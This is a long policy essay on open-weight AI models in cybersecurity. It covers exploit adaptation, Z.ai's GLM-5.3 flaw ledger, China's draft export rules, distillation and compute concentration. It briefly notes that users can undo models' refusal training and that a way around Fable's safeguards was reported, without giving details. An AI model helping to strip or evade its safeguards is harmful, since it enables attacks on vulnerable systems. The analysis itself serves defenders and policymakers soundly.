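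Attacks on PHP did less damage than the number of attempts suggests because an exploit built for one server rarely works on another. When Hacktron tested how well models could adapt an exploit to a different server, closed frontier models did it in hours, while the open-weight models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. The company would like to rely less on closed models, so it had little reason to exaggerate their lead.

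Disclosure caused some harm even where attacks failed. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution. Hundreds of non-working exploits for the PHP flaws also appeared online, and security workers had to check each one. A weak model can produce non-working exploits as easily as a strong one, so open-weight models could add to this work before they lead to many successful attacks.

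### Z.ai's disclosure ledger

The largest published result for defenders using an open-weight model comes from Z.ai. The company and Chinese security teams ran its systems on open-source projects before it released GLM-5.3's weights. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, counted after experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. It tracks them in a public ledger that records whether each flaw has been disclosed.

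These are Z.ai's own figures. When it announced the model in August, it had disclosed only 53 of the flaws, so outsiders could check about 2% of the total. The others were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects, which is normal practice.

The ledger nevertheless shows that an embargo gives little protection once the weights are public. Z.ai waited about two weeks before releasing them. At the faster rate in the toy model, maintainers fix 16% of the known flaws in that time. Anyone who then downloaded GLM-5.3 could search the same projects for the rest, and the Firefox experiment suggests the model would find some of them again. Z.ai may have notified many projects earlier, which would have given them more time to fix the flaws.

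The number of flaws discovered is also a poor measure of how much safer users have become. Mozilla's 271 fixes reached its users in a single Firefox release. Z.ai's 2,436 findings went to 269 projects, some of which probably have only a few volunteers to write the repairs. The PHP repairs relied heavily on volunteers even with help from OpenAI and several security companies.

### Was an open Mythos tolerable?

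Anthropic and the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) agree that powerful hacking models are spreading, but they draw different lessons. In its September warning about GLM-5.3, Anthropic stressed that users could change the model's safeguards as well as obtain its skills, which makes the release itself the problem. The agencies warned in June that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" and called on organisations to prepare. Uren takes their call to mean that it is no longer possible to keep such models from attackers, and he wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their systems.

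Some weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects AI*, argued that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected more incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump in risk. He cited GLM-5.3, which in his view had reached Mythos's level and had been public for over a month without much visible change.

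That evidence supports a weaker claim than the one he made. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Mythos Preview, and defenders had been repairing flaws throughout that time. In the toy model, about a fifth of the known flaws would have remained by then, whereas all of them, including the 271 in Firefox, would still have been unrepaired if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. A quiet September may mean that the delay worked, or that attackers had not yet learned to use GLM-5.3, since they also need time to build harnesses.

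At the end of October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he still largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step towards harm. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

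His second position fits the record better. By the end of November there had been confirmed break-ins and a lot of emergency work, but no public case of an open-weight model causing a national disaster. Whether the damage is tolerable is still an open question. A large company may see October as a costly month, but a small hospital that loses its appointment system for a week could see it very differently.

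Saxe took the risk from GLM-5.2 more seriously than Lambert did, but opposed stricter limits on closed models. He argued that governments and laboratories were keeping Mythos from defenders, even though its developer could monitor its use, while attackers could run GLM-5.2 in private. He wanted security teams and the companies that supply them to get the strongest models as fast as possible, even if some attackers also got access. The events of October strongly support this view, because closed models found the PHP flaws before any known attack, and wider access might have uncovered other flaws sooner.

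Faster adoption helps only those who can act on what the models find. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch, as The Next Web reports, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue had argued that systems like the one his company used could stop millions of other attacks. Delangue is describing organisations with engineers and a model ready to use. An open-weight model may well help them more than it helps their attackers, especially if they can ship repairs every week as browser makers do. Owners of old routers and unsupported PHP servers are more likely to lose, because attackers can use the model against flaws that no one is repairing.

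AI could eventually help those owners as well. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes organisations that find flaws in their suppliers' software and write their own patches. The Czech programmer Ondřej Surý did similar work by hand in October, helping to provide security updates for older PHP versions. A hospital with a downloaded model and the source code could try to patch a booking system whose maker has closed down. It would still have to test the patch, take the system offline to install it, and take responsibility for any lost appointments.

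## Who supplies the weights and who can stop

Nobody can take back a model that an institution has already downloaded, but the developer can withhold the next version. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* listed 410,074 downloads in one month, and others had published 37 compressed versions of the model. Some of those downloads were probably repeats by automated systems, but there are still far too many copies for any government to recall. Whether GLM-5.3 gets a downloadable successor depends on Z.ai and, increasingly, on the Chinese government.

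### How a frozen copy ages

A security model loses value even if it keeps working, because attackers move on to newer models. If the length of security tasks that the best models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, the best models a year from now will complete tasks about 5.9 times as long as today's best can (2^(12/4.7)). A hospital that keeps the same model for that year will be much worse equipped against attackers who use newer models, even though its defenses against older ones will be as good as before.

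Its model also eventually stops finding flaws in the same code, as Opus 4.8 did in Semgrep's repeated scans. A frozen model is still useful for checking new code and reading logs, but it will keep missing the flaws it missed the first time.

The hospital can make some updates itself. It can connect the harness to current lists of known flaws, improve the harness, and train the model on the hospital's incident records. Raising the model's general skill is much harder, though Z.ai managed it for GLM-5.3 without a new base model. If Z.ai stopped publishing, a group of national agencies could in principle continue from GLM-5.3's weights. To retrain the whole model, they would need at least 11 large servers, thousands of computer-graded practice tasks, and engineers who know how to use them.

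Few outsiders seem to retrain GLM-5.3. Z.ai's page lists only three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. Compression makes a model easier to run but doesn't give it new abilities. However, the count wouldn't include a copy that an agency retrained in private.

### The suppliers in late 2026

Chinese companies published the strongest open weights for security work. Z.ai's page compares GLM-5.3 with models from three Chinese rivals, and two of those companies have since changed what they release.

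| Developer | Model tested | CyberGym score | ExploitGym tasks completed in six hours, of 869 | Later flagship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 130 | |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, August version | 83.3% | No result | |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 70 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with reduced offensive ability |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 78.5% | 26 | Qwen4-Max, without weights |

Z.ai ran the ExploitGym tests of its rivals' models itself, so the exact scores should be read with some caution. But the four companies' models are clearly much closer at finding known flaws than at building exploits. An agency that mainly wants to find flaws could lose any one of these suppliers without losing much capability, but losing Z.ai would weaken any exploit work it does.

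The American and European alternatives are weaker or less well tested. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which puts it ahead of every American and European open model available then. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b did well on Fort's short tests, but it dates from August 2025, which is old for a security model. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell it. NVIDIA releases much of the training data for its Nemotron models, which makes them easier to inspect, and its own licence allows commercial use. Meta's licence for Llama is more restrictive.

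Mistral is the obvious European candidate. It published Large 4 after CAISI's assessment, and its claims about the model's security skills still need an independent test. An institution may still reasonably choose Large 4 if it cares more about its supplier's government than about a slightly higher benchmark score.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be prohibited and 17 restricted, meaning that Chinese companies would need a licence to export them, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

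The entry that matters most for open weights restricts the core technology of large models, including weights, source code, architecture and training methods. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the entry covers any model that meets at least one of three tests.

The first is 10^26 arithmetic operations during training, a threshold that President Biden's executive order of 2023 had also used. A common approximation for the number of operations is

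operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, so Moonshot AI would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. ChinaTalk reports Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. No Chinese model had crossed it by 20 October.

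The second test covers more models because it counts all parameters, active or not. The limit is two trillion, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. ChinaTalk lists three other Chinese models above the limit, one from Baidu and two from Alibaba. GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion, is well below it. The limit covers four models today but could soon cover most flagships, since several laboratories already have models near or above one trillion. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion.

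The third test is whether a model ranks among the world's top ten. The ranking may be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of requests a model handles, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts. GLM-5.3 could therefore qualify through its security skills despite its size. A developer can keep a model slightly below two trillion parameters but has little control over its rank.

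A separate entry covers models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times says this condition applies together with the two-trillion limit. The law firms and ChinaTalk treat the two as separate, which would make the rules broader. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model may be exempt from this entry if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training material and the developer meets several other conditions.

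### Different routes abroad

The commerce ministry's Q&A, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), explains how the draft rules would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model to foreigners.

| How a foreign hospital gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| It uses the developer's API, app or online service | Outside the controls |
| It runs a lightweight version on its own devices | Outside the controls |
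| It downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| It downloads weights that the developer is about to publish | The developer needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| It uses a copy on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | The developer needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| It receives a private copy of unpublished weights for its own servers | The developer needs an ordinary licence |

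The ministry promises that automatic licences will be available almost as soon as a company files for them, and presents this as support for open release. A developer that wanted to publish its models could probably continue to do so with little extra paperwork. But selling access through an API needs no licence, so the rules would make it slightly easier for a Chinese company to sell access to a model than to give the model away. A hospital that buys access depends on its supplier for every request.

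The ministry also promises more help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. A poor country's cyber agency might therefore find it easier to get a private copy of a strong Chinese model if its government joins. Japanese banks seem to have obtained Mythos partly through similar diplomacy with Washington.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register any export of listed technology in advance, and exports already under way must be registered too. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of licensing model weights to a foreign user. The ministry learns from the registrations who is exporting what, but registering is not a request for permission. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It also noticed that the form includes a question about exports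 made without a contract, which may refer to open release.

### The entries on security tools

The draft divides AI security technology into restricted and prohibited groups. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists AI-assisted vulnerability discovery as restricted if it meets certain benchmarks. The prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code, adapts to evade defences and produces new variants automatically, if it passes set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure or military or core government systems.

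According to Akin, automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies. A developer could therefore file a form and publish the weights if its model counted as a tool for finding flaws, but would have no licence to apply for if the same model counted as a malicious-code generator.

Strong general models such as GLM-5.3 can do both, though they are not dedicated attack systems. During the interim period, companies must judge for themselves whether a listed entry covers their technology, and a cautious company might decide that it is safest to publish a model with weaker offensive skills.

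The exemption for published technology applies to every AI entry, including prohibited ones. GLM-5.3's weights are already public, so they should remain outside the controls regardless of how the ministry views the model's exploits. A more capable successor would not be exempt until Z.ai published it.

Two more entries concern agents. One restricts the technology for planning tasks, using tools and coordinating several agents, if it passes certain thresholds. These are the main functions of a harness, so a Chinese university might also need an automatic licence to publish an advanced one. The other prohibits the export of high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, describes these as agents that serve "key national information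 infrastructure". On that reading, the ban is meant to protect systems built for China's own networks. If the final text is broader, it could also stop a Chinese company from supplying a defensive agent to a foreign power grid.

### After the consultation closed

The consultation ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. The registration duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

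Chinese AI companies changed their releases without waiting for the proposed export ban. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, without releasing its weights, although it had published those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The next day, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) described reduced offensive abilities in recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI.

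People who expect open release to end can cite these decisions as evidence. Alibaba had the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world, and it closed its flagship a month after the government proposed to control models of that size. Its rivals will face the same choice if their next models also pass two trillion parameters.

Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues instead that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. The automatic licences and the exemption for published work support this reading, because a government that wanted to end open release would have had no reason to include them. Global Times likewise quotes Chinese analysts who call the revision routine and say it won't impede international exchange.

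Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max is weaker evidence than it looks, because the draft would probably have let the company publish them with an automatic licence, and Alibaba had a commercial reason not to. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens for the model, and withholding the weights prevents other companies from hosting it at a lower price. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised smaller versions of the series soon. It also links the model's stronger security measures to worries about open weights, so caution may have contributed to the decision.

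The draft's text therefore fits the reserve-power reading better. That only partly reassures an agency that relies on Chinese models, since the ministry could stop granting automatic licences without changing the rest of the rules. On the other hand, ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for published models gives developers a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final.

### Delays and weaker models

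Two months before the draft, Z.ai had voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The company says on its page that the model's cyber skills developed faster than it had expected as it scaled up post-training. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai did security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release.

For those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was as closed as Mythos had been in April, with access limited to a few security partners that Z.ai chose. Unlike Mythos, it was then released, and outsiders had the same weights as the partners. But a developer could delay a release by six months instead of two weeks, and nobody outside Z.ai could have forced it to keep its promise.

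Published accounts differ on GLM-5.3's licence. A bank or ministry that wants to rely on the model should therefore keep the licence file that came with its download. New terms for a later version would not normally change the rights that came with an earlier one.

According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before its release in November, and Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies had reason to worry about misuse, because CrowdStrike, an American security company, had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

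Removing offensive security material from a model's training data works better than training the model to refuse, because a user can undo refusals but would have to teach the model how to build an exploit if it had never learned. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called this approach "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not a complete solution.

It also has a drawback for defenders. The recent Chinese models reportedly combine weaker offensive abilities with better defensive ones, which should suit a hospital that wants to analyse logs or draft repairs. But a national agency that builds exploits to prove that flaws are real may find a newer model worse than GLM-5.3. It could keep using the old model for that job, but that model would become increasingly outdated.

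### Learning from closed models

A supplier can also lose the means to improve. Some open-weight developers may depend on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. An API normally returns only text, so the developer collects many answers from the stronger model and trains its own to predict them. The training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

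where p is the probability that the weaker model gives to each token the stronger one wrote. If the collected answers show how the stronger model works through a task, including its mistakes and corrections, the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result.

If open-weight models improve mainly in this way, institutions that use them to avoid relying on American laboratories still rely on those laboratories indirectly. The laboratories could slow the next open model by closing accounts, hiding their models' reasoning or keeping their best models from the public.

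OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, saying that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples to train their R1 model, though they acknowledged that their base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text.

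Anthropic sees what passes through its accounts, so it is well placed to know that someone collected the answers, but it cannot tell how much they improved the resulting models. It also competes with the companies it accused and supports limits on their access to chips.

GLM-5.3 is a useful test case because its large recent improvement came from post-training, the stage at which a developer would use another model's answers. But post-training can also work without those answers. The model attempts a task thousands of times, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and the developer trains the model on those. Security tasks suit this method well because a computer can check whether a program crashed or an exploit ran. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 100,000 attempts produce about 1,000 successful examples.

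The method is harder to start when the model never succeeds, as happened when GLM-5.2 attempted full code execution on ExploitBench. The developer can then begin with easier flaws, reward partial progress such as crashing the program, or show the model a few examples from people or a stronger model.

Access restrictions make it unlikely that Z.ai simply copied this skill. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was public but passed requests for exploits to Opus 4.8, which scored well below GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. A model that only imitated Opus 4.8 would not normally beat it by so much. Z.ai could still have used closed models' output to train GLM-5.3 in general programming and planning, or got exploit examples through someone else's account.

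Distillation probably helps open-weight developers catch up sooner and at lower cost. If the American laboratories prevented it, the lag would probably grow, but developers with strong base models and tasks a computer can grade could still improve their models.

### American proposals

Members of the US Congress have proposed both broad and narrow restrictions on Chinese models. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology. The No Adversarial AI Act, a much narrower bill from June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and several other countries, with some exceptions. In October 2026, The Straits Times still listed possible American sanctions among the Chinese industry's worries.

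A ban on federal use would not stop a private American hospital from running GLM-5.3, and neither that ban nor a broader one would remove a copy from a server in Nairobi. But a broad ban could affect foreign users who rent from American cloud companies. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon Web Services, which would have to obey an American order. Hugging Face would too if the order covered downloads, though Z.ai could still publish the weights on a Chinese site. An agency with its own machines would then lose only some convenience, while one that rented from an American cloud company would have to find another host.

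The other American approach is to support domestic open models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed them, partly because foreign governments and companies might adopt them as a standard. The following month, the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for science. The institute publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, so a security agency could inspect its models much more thoroughly than it could inspect GLM-5.3.

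The funding is modest for this purpose, since one leading system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a security agency needs new versions for as long as attackers keep getting them. NVIDIA has a reason to keep funding open models because people who run them buy its chips, while OpenAI has less reason to publish a model as good as the ones it sells.

An American model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be useful even to institutions that trust Chinese models. Most published cyber reasoning systems can switch models with little new code, so an agency could test both models and keep both installed. It would then lose access to new versions only if developers in both countries stopped publishing them, whether by choice or under government orders.

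## What spreads and what stays with a few laboratories

Open release spreads some parts of security capability much further than others, so it weakens the leading laboratories' position only in some respects. An agency in Nairobi can copy GLM-5.3's weights and a published harness within a day, but not OpenAI's data centres, Anthropic's staff or the list of flaws that either company found last week.

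### Seven layers of capability

| Layer | Who holds it | What open release changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Anyone, up to the level of the best open-weight model; only the developers above that | A great deal, after a delay of some months |
| System designs | Anyone, for published harnesses; companies keep others secret | A great deal, since users can run a published design without a laboratory's permission |
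| Computing power for use | Mostly American cloud companies | Users can switch hosts or buy a server |
| Computing power for training | A few laboratories and the cloud companies that rent to them | Others can build on a finished model but can't train a leading one |
| Skilled people | Laboratories, security companies and large states | Little at first, though engineers can learn by working with the models |
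| Knowledge of unrepaired flaws | Whoever searches first with the best model, and the maintainers they inform | Others can find some of the same flaws later |
| Power to decide who gets access | Developers and their governments | It ends for a published model and continues for the next one |

Weights and designs spread furthest because they are so easy to copy. Skills spread slowly. A university can teach with GLM-5.3 and a competition finalist's code, but its graduates still need years of practice.

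### Who has the chips

Estimates of how concentrated computing power is depend on whether they group chips by owner, location or user. Epoch AI measures all three in H100-equivalents, which express each AI chip's speed as a number of NVIDIA H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

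OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's working supply of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

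That leaves plenty of chips for running open-weight models. If sixty national agencies each ran one copy of GLM-5.3 on 16 H100s, they would need 960 chips, or 0.006% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. A lack of money and staff will stop most agencies long before a global shortage of chips does.

The laboratories' advantage is how many copies of a model they can run at once. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its products. One per cent of that half could run about 540 copies of a model the size of GLM-5.3. OpenAI could search many more programs in a weekend than an agency with one server could in a year.

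The difference is even greater for training. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. *Compute Forecast*, by Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios for European AI, forecasts that Europe's larger AI data centres will reach a combined capacity of about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

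Concentration may also increase. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI works through what would happen if the two largest users began with 20% of the total and kept growing at those rates:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The laboratories' share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since the laboratories can't keep growing faster than the industry that supplies them.

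American laboratories own most of the world's chips, but Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the frontier with a small share. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had acquired 660,000 H100-equivalents through smuggling by the end of 2025, about a third of its total of roughly two million. OpenAI alone used only slightly fewer than that total. Chinese developers may have made up some of the difference by training on the outputs of American models.

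### Flaws that few people know about

A list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker only until users have installed the repairs. Anthropic has been adding to its list much faster than maintainers can shorten it. Openwall (2026), a security project, quoted the company's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) had updated it by November:

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May | 2 November |
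| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled. The number still unrepaired is probably lower, because some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic.

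Anthropic also knew of suspected flaws that it had not yet reported. By its first Glasswing update in May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 in open-source code, about 14 for every one on the dashboard, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic said people had checked 1,752 of these and found 90.6% to be real. The company has people review findings before it reports them, which protects volunteers from false alarms but leaves the unreported ones with Anthropic until then.

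In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding details of the flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing them would have shown attackers where to look. But without the details, outsiders couldn't judge how dangerous the flaws were or whether Anthropic was reporting the right ones first.

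Others sometimes find the same flaws as the laboratories. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed several entries in Anthropic's records where the repair seemed to predate the report. In one case, AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Open-weight models should make duplicate discoveries more common. GLM-5.3, for example, found an unknown Firefox flaw in every attempt. This makes the laboratories' knowledge less exclusive, but the next person to find a flaw may be an attacker, who won't report it.

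### Who can say no

Governments share the power to decide who gets access, as the June order against Anthropic showed. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards just before the order. A public clash over military use of Claude had also damaged relations between Anthropic and the government. The think tank warns that officials can use the same controls to reduce risk and to discipline a company that displeases them.

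Anthropic may itself have encouraged the AI export ban. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics blame the company for helping to bring it about. The article cites a *Financial Times* count of what Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in 2026, in which risk, regulation and restrictions accounted for 5 of every 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 at OpenAI. The count doesn't show what persuaded the White House.

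### The floor and the gap

A better open-weight model raises the floor, which is what anyone can do with a downloaded model and published software. The gap between that floor and what the leading laboratories can do shrinks only if the laboratories improve more slowly than the floor rises.

Suppose the leading closed model can complete security tasks that take an expert 8 hours, that this length doubles every five months, and that open-weight models stay five months behind. The 8-hour figure is invented, but the doubling time and the lag are close to AISI's estimates.

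| Month | Leaders | Floor | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 10 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 15 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |

After 15 months, anyone can do tasks eight times as long as before. The gap is still five months, and the leaders can still do tasks twice as long as everyone else can. Measured in hours, though, the gap has also grown eightfold. For a lag ℓ and a doubling time d, the relation is

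floor / leaders = 2^(−ℓ/d)

so the ratio changes only if the lag or the doubling time does. Even a shorter lag might not prevent the gap in hours from growing. If open-weight developers halved their lag by month 15, the floor would be 45 hours and the gap 19, nearly five times what it was at the start.

For tasks of fixed difficulty, what matters is the floor, meaning the capability that open-weight models make available to everyone. A log of 17,600 intruder actions doesn't get harder to read when Anthropic releases a better model, so a hospital that can read it with GLM-5.2 doesn't need Mythos for that task. Much ordinary crime also depends on the floor, because a gang doesn't need the best model to attack servers that nobody has updated. The same is true of some intelligence work, such as estimating where people live from their posts, which Kimi K3 did almost as well as Mythos 5.

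The gap between open-weight and leading models matters when one side wins by finding what the other has missed. A ministry's network might have 100 flaws, of which the ministry's open-weight tool finds 70. A foreign intelligence service with a leading model finds the same 70 and another 20, so it still has 20 ways in after the ministry repairs everything it found. A year later, the ministry's tool finds 85 of the original 100 and the service's finds 95, which leaves the service 10 ways in after further repairs. Better open-weight tools have made the spies' work harder but haven't kept them out. Contests over browsers, well-defended company networks and government secrets often follow this pattern, as does any race to learn of a flaw first.

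### The argument for dispersal

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made concentration a political dispute in Washington, where the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release set off an industry campaign to defend open weights. On 24 July, NVIDIA, Meta and 22 other organisations joined Microsoft in signing its open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

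Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the original list of signatories. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic never did. AI Central's *Cui Bono* counts more than 270 signatories within two weeks.

The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers", and that open weights give customers an alternative to those providers. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

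Economists call this an outside option, and it can be worth money even to a customer who never uses it. The most that a customer should pay for a closed model is

highest price = value of closed model − (value of open model − cost of running it)

Suppose a closed security model is worth $1 million a year to a group of hospitals. An open-weight model is worth $700,000 to them and costs $400,000 to run, leaving them $300,000 better off. The hospitals might pay up to $1 million for the closed model if they had no alternative, but with the open-weight model available they should pay no more than $700,000, because above that price they would gain less than $300,000.

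The weak premise is that the hospitals could run the open-weight model. If they have no engineers and would have to spend $800,000 to hire some, the alternative would cost them more than it is worth, and the closed model's developer can safely ignore it. An institution also has little bargaining strength if it needs to win a contest that depends on the capability gap between the two models, because the open-weight model isn't good enough for that purpose.

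The timing of Anthropic's decisions is consistent with bargaining pressure. It opened applications for Mythos 39 days after the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights, and its prices fell by more than two-thirds between April and November. But OpenAI was competing for the same customers, and Anthropic had announced in June that it wanted to expand access. Nobody outside the company can tell how much GLM-5.3 contributed.

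Open weights also limit a firm's power to choose whom it protects, since the makers of a small hospital's booking system can examine their own code without persuading Anthropic that it matters. This argument assumes that the people a laboratory leaves out are mostly defenders. Open weights are equally available to a ransomware gang that would have failed the laboratory's identity check, so the argument depends on defenders gaining more from open access than attackers do.

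The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. Its signatories argue that openness has made software more secure and may do the same for AI. Wang Zhiyuan, in a commentary for the Chinese site Huxiu, objects that outsiders can test weights but can't read them like source code, and that testing alone gives less reason for trust.

Free model weights could spread control over AI models while concentrating control over the computers that run them. Someone who runs an open-weight model instead of paying Anthropic still needs chips, and will probably buy them from NVIDIA or rent them from a cloud company. Much of any business Anthropic loses could therefore go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and all of them except Oracle signed the letter.

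### Why power may stay where it is

The leading laboratories have each advance to themselves for the first months. In the intelligence contest above, the service knows of flaws during those months that the ministry can't find. Amodei adds in his reply to the letter, published by Anthropic on 27 July, that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its armed forces and security services. Open release doesn't create or close the gap between such a model and those available to everyone else.

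This reply depends on the leaders turning an early model into a lasting advantage, but in security the advantage often expires. Once Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found, attackers could not use them against an updated browser. Several laboratories are also competing for the lead, and OpenAI matched Mythos on some tests within weeks. The reply is most persuasive for espionage, because spies can use a few months of secret access to copy files that stay valuable for years.

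Large states may also gain more from a free model than small ones, because they have more people to use it. If a downloaded model lets every analyst do the work of two, a state with 1,000 analysts gains the equivalent of 1,000 more and a state with five gains five. The ratio between them remains 200 to 1, but the difference doubles from 995 analysts to 1,990.

The example assumes that the large state had nothing as good before. The United States can use its own laboratories' closed models, and China can ask its developers for unpublished ones, so a public download adds less for them. Countries in the middle, such as France or Singapore, probably gain most, because they have engineers and servers but no laboratory of their own at the level of Mythos. The poorest states start with the least capability and would benefit greatly from a working tool, but they are the least able to build one. Open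 weights may therefore narrow the gap between the top and the middle but widen the gap between the middle and the bottom.

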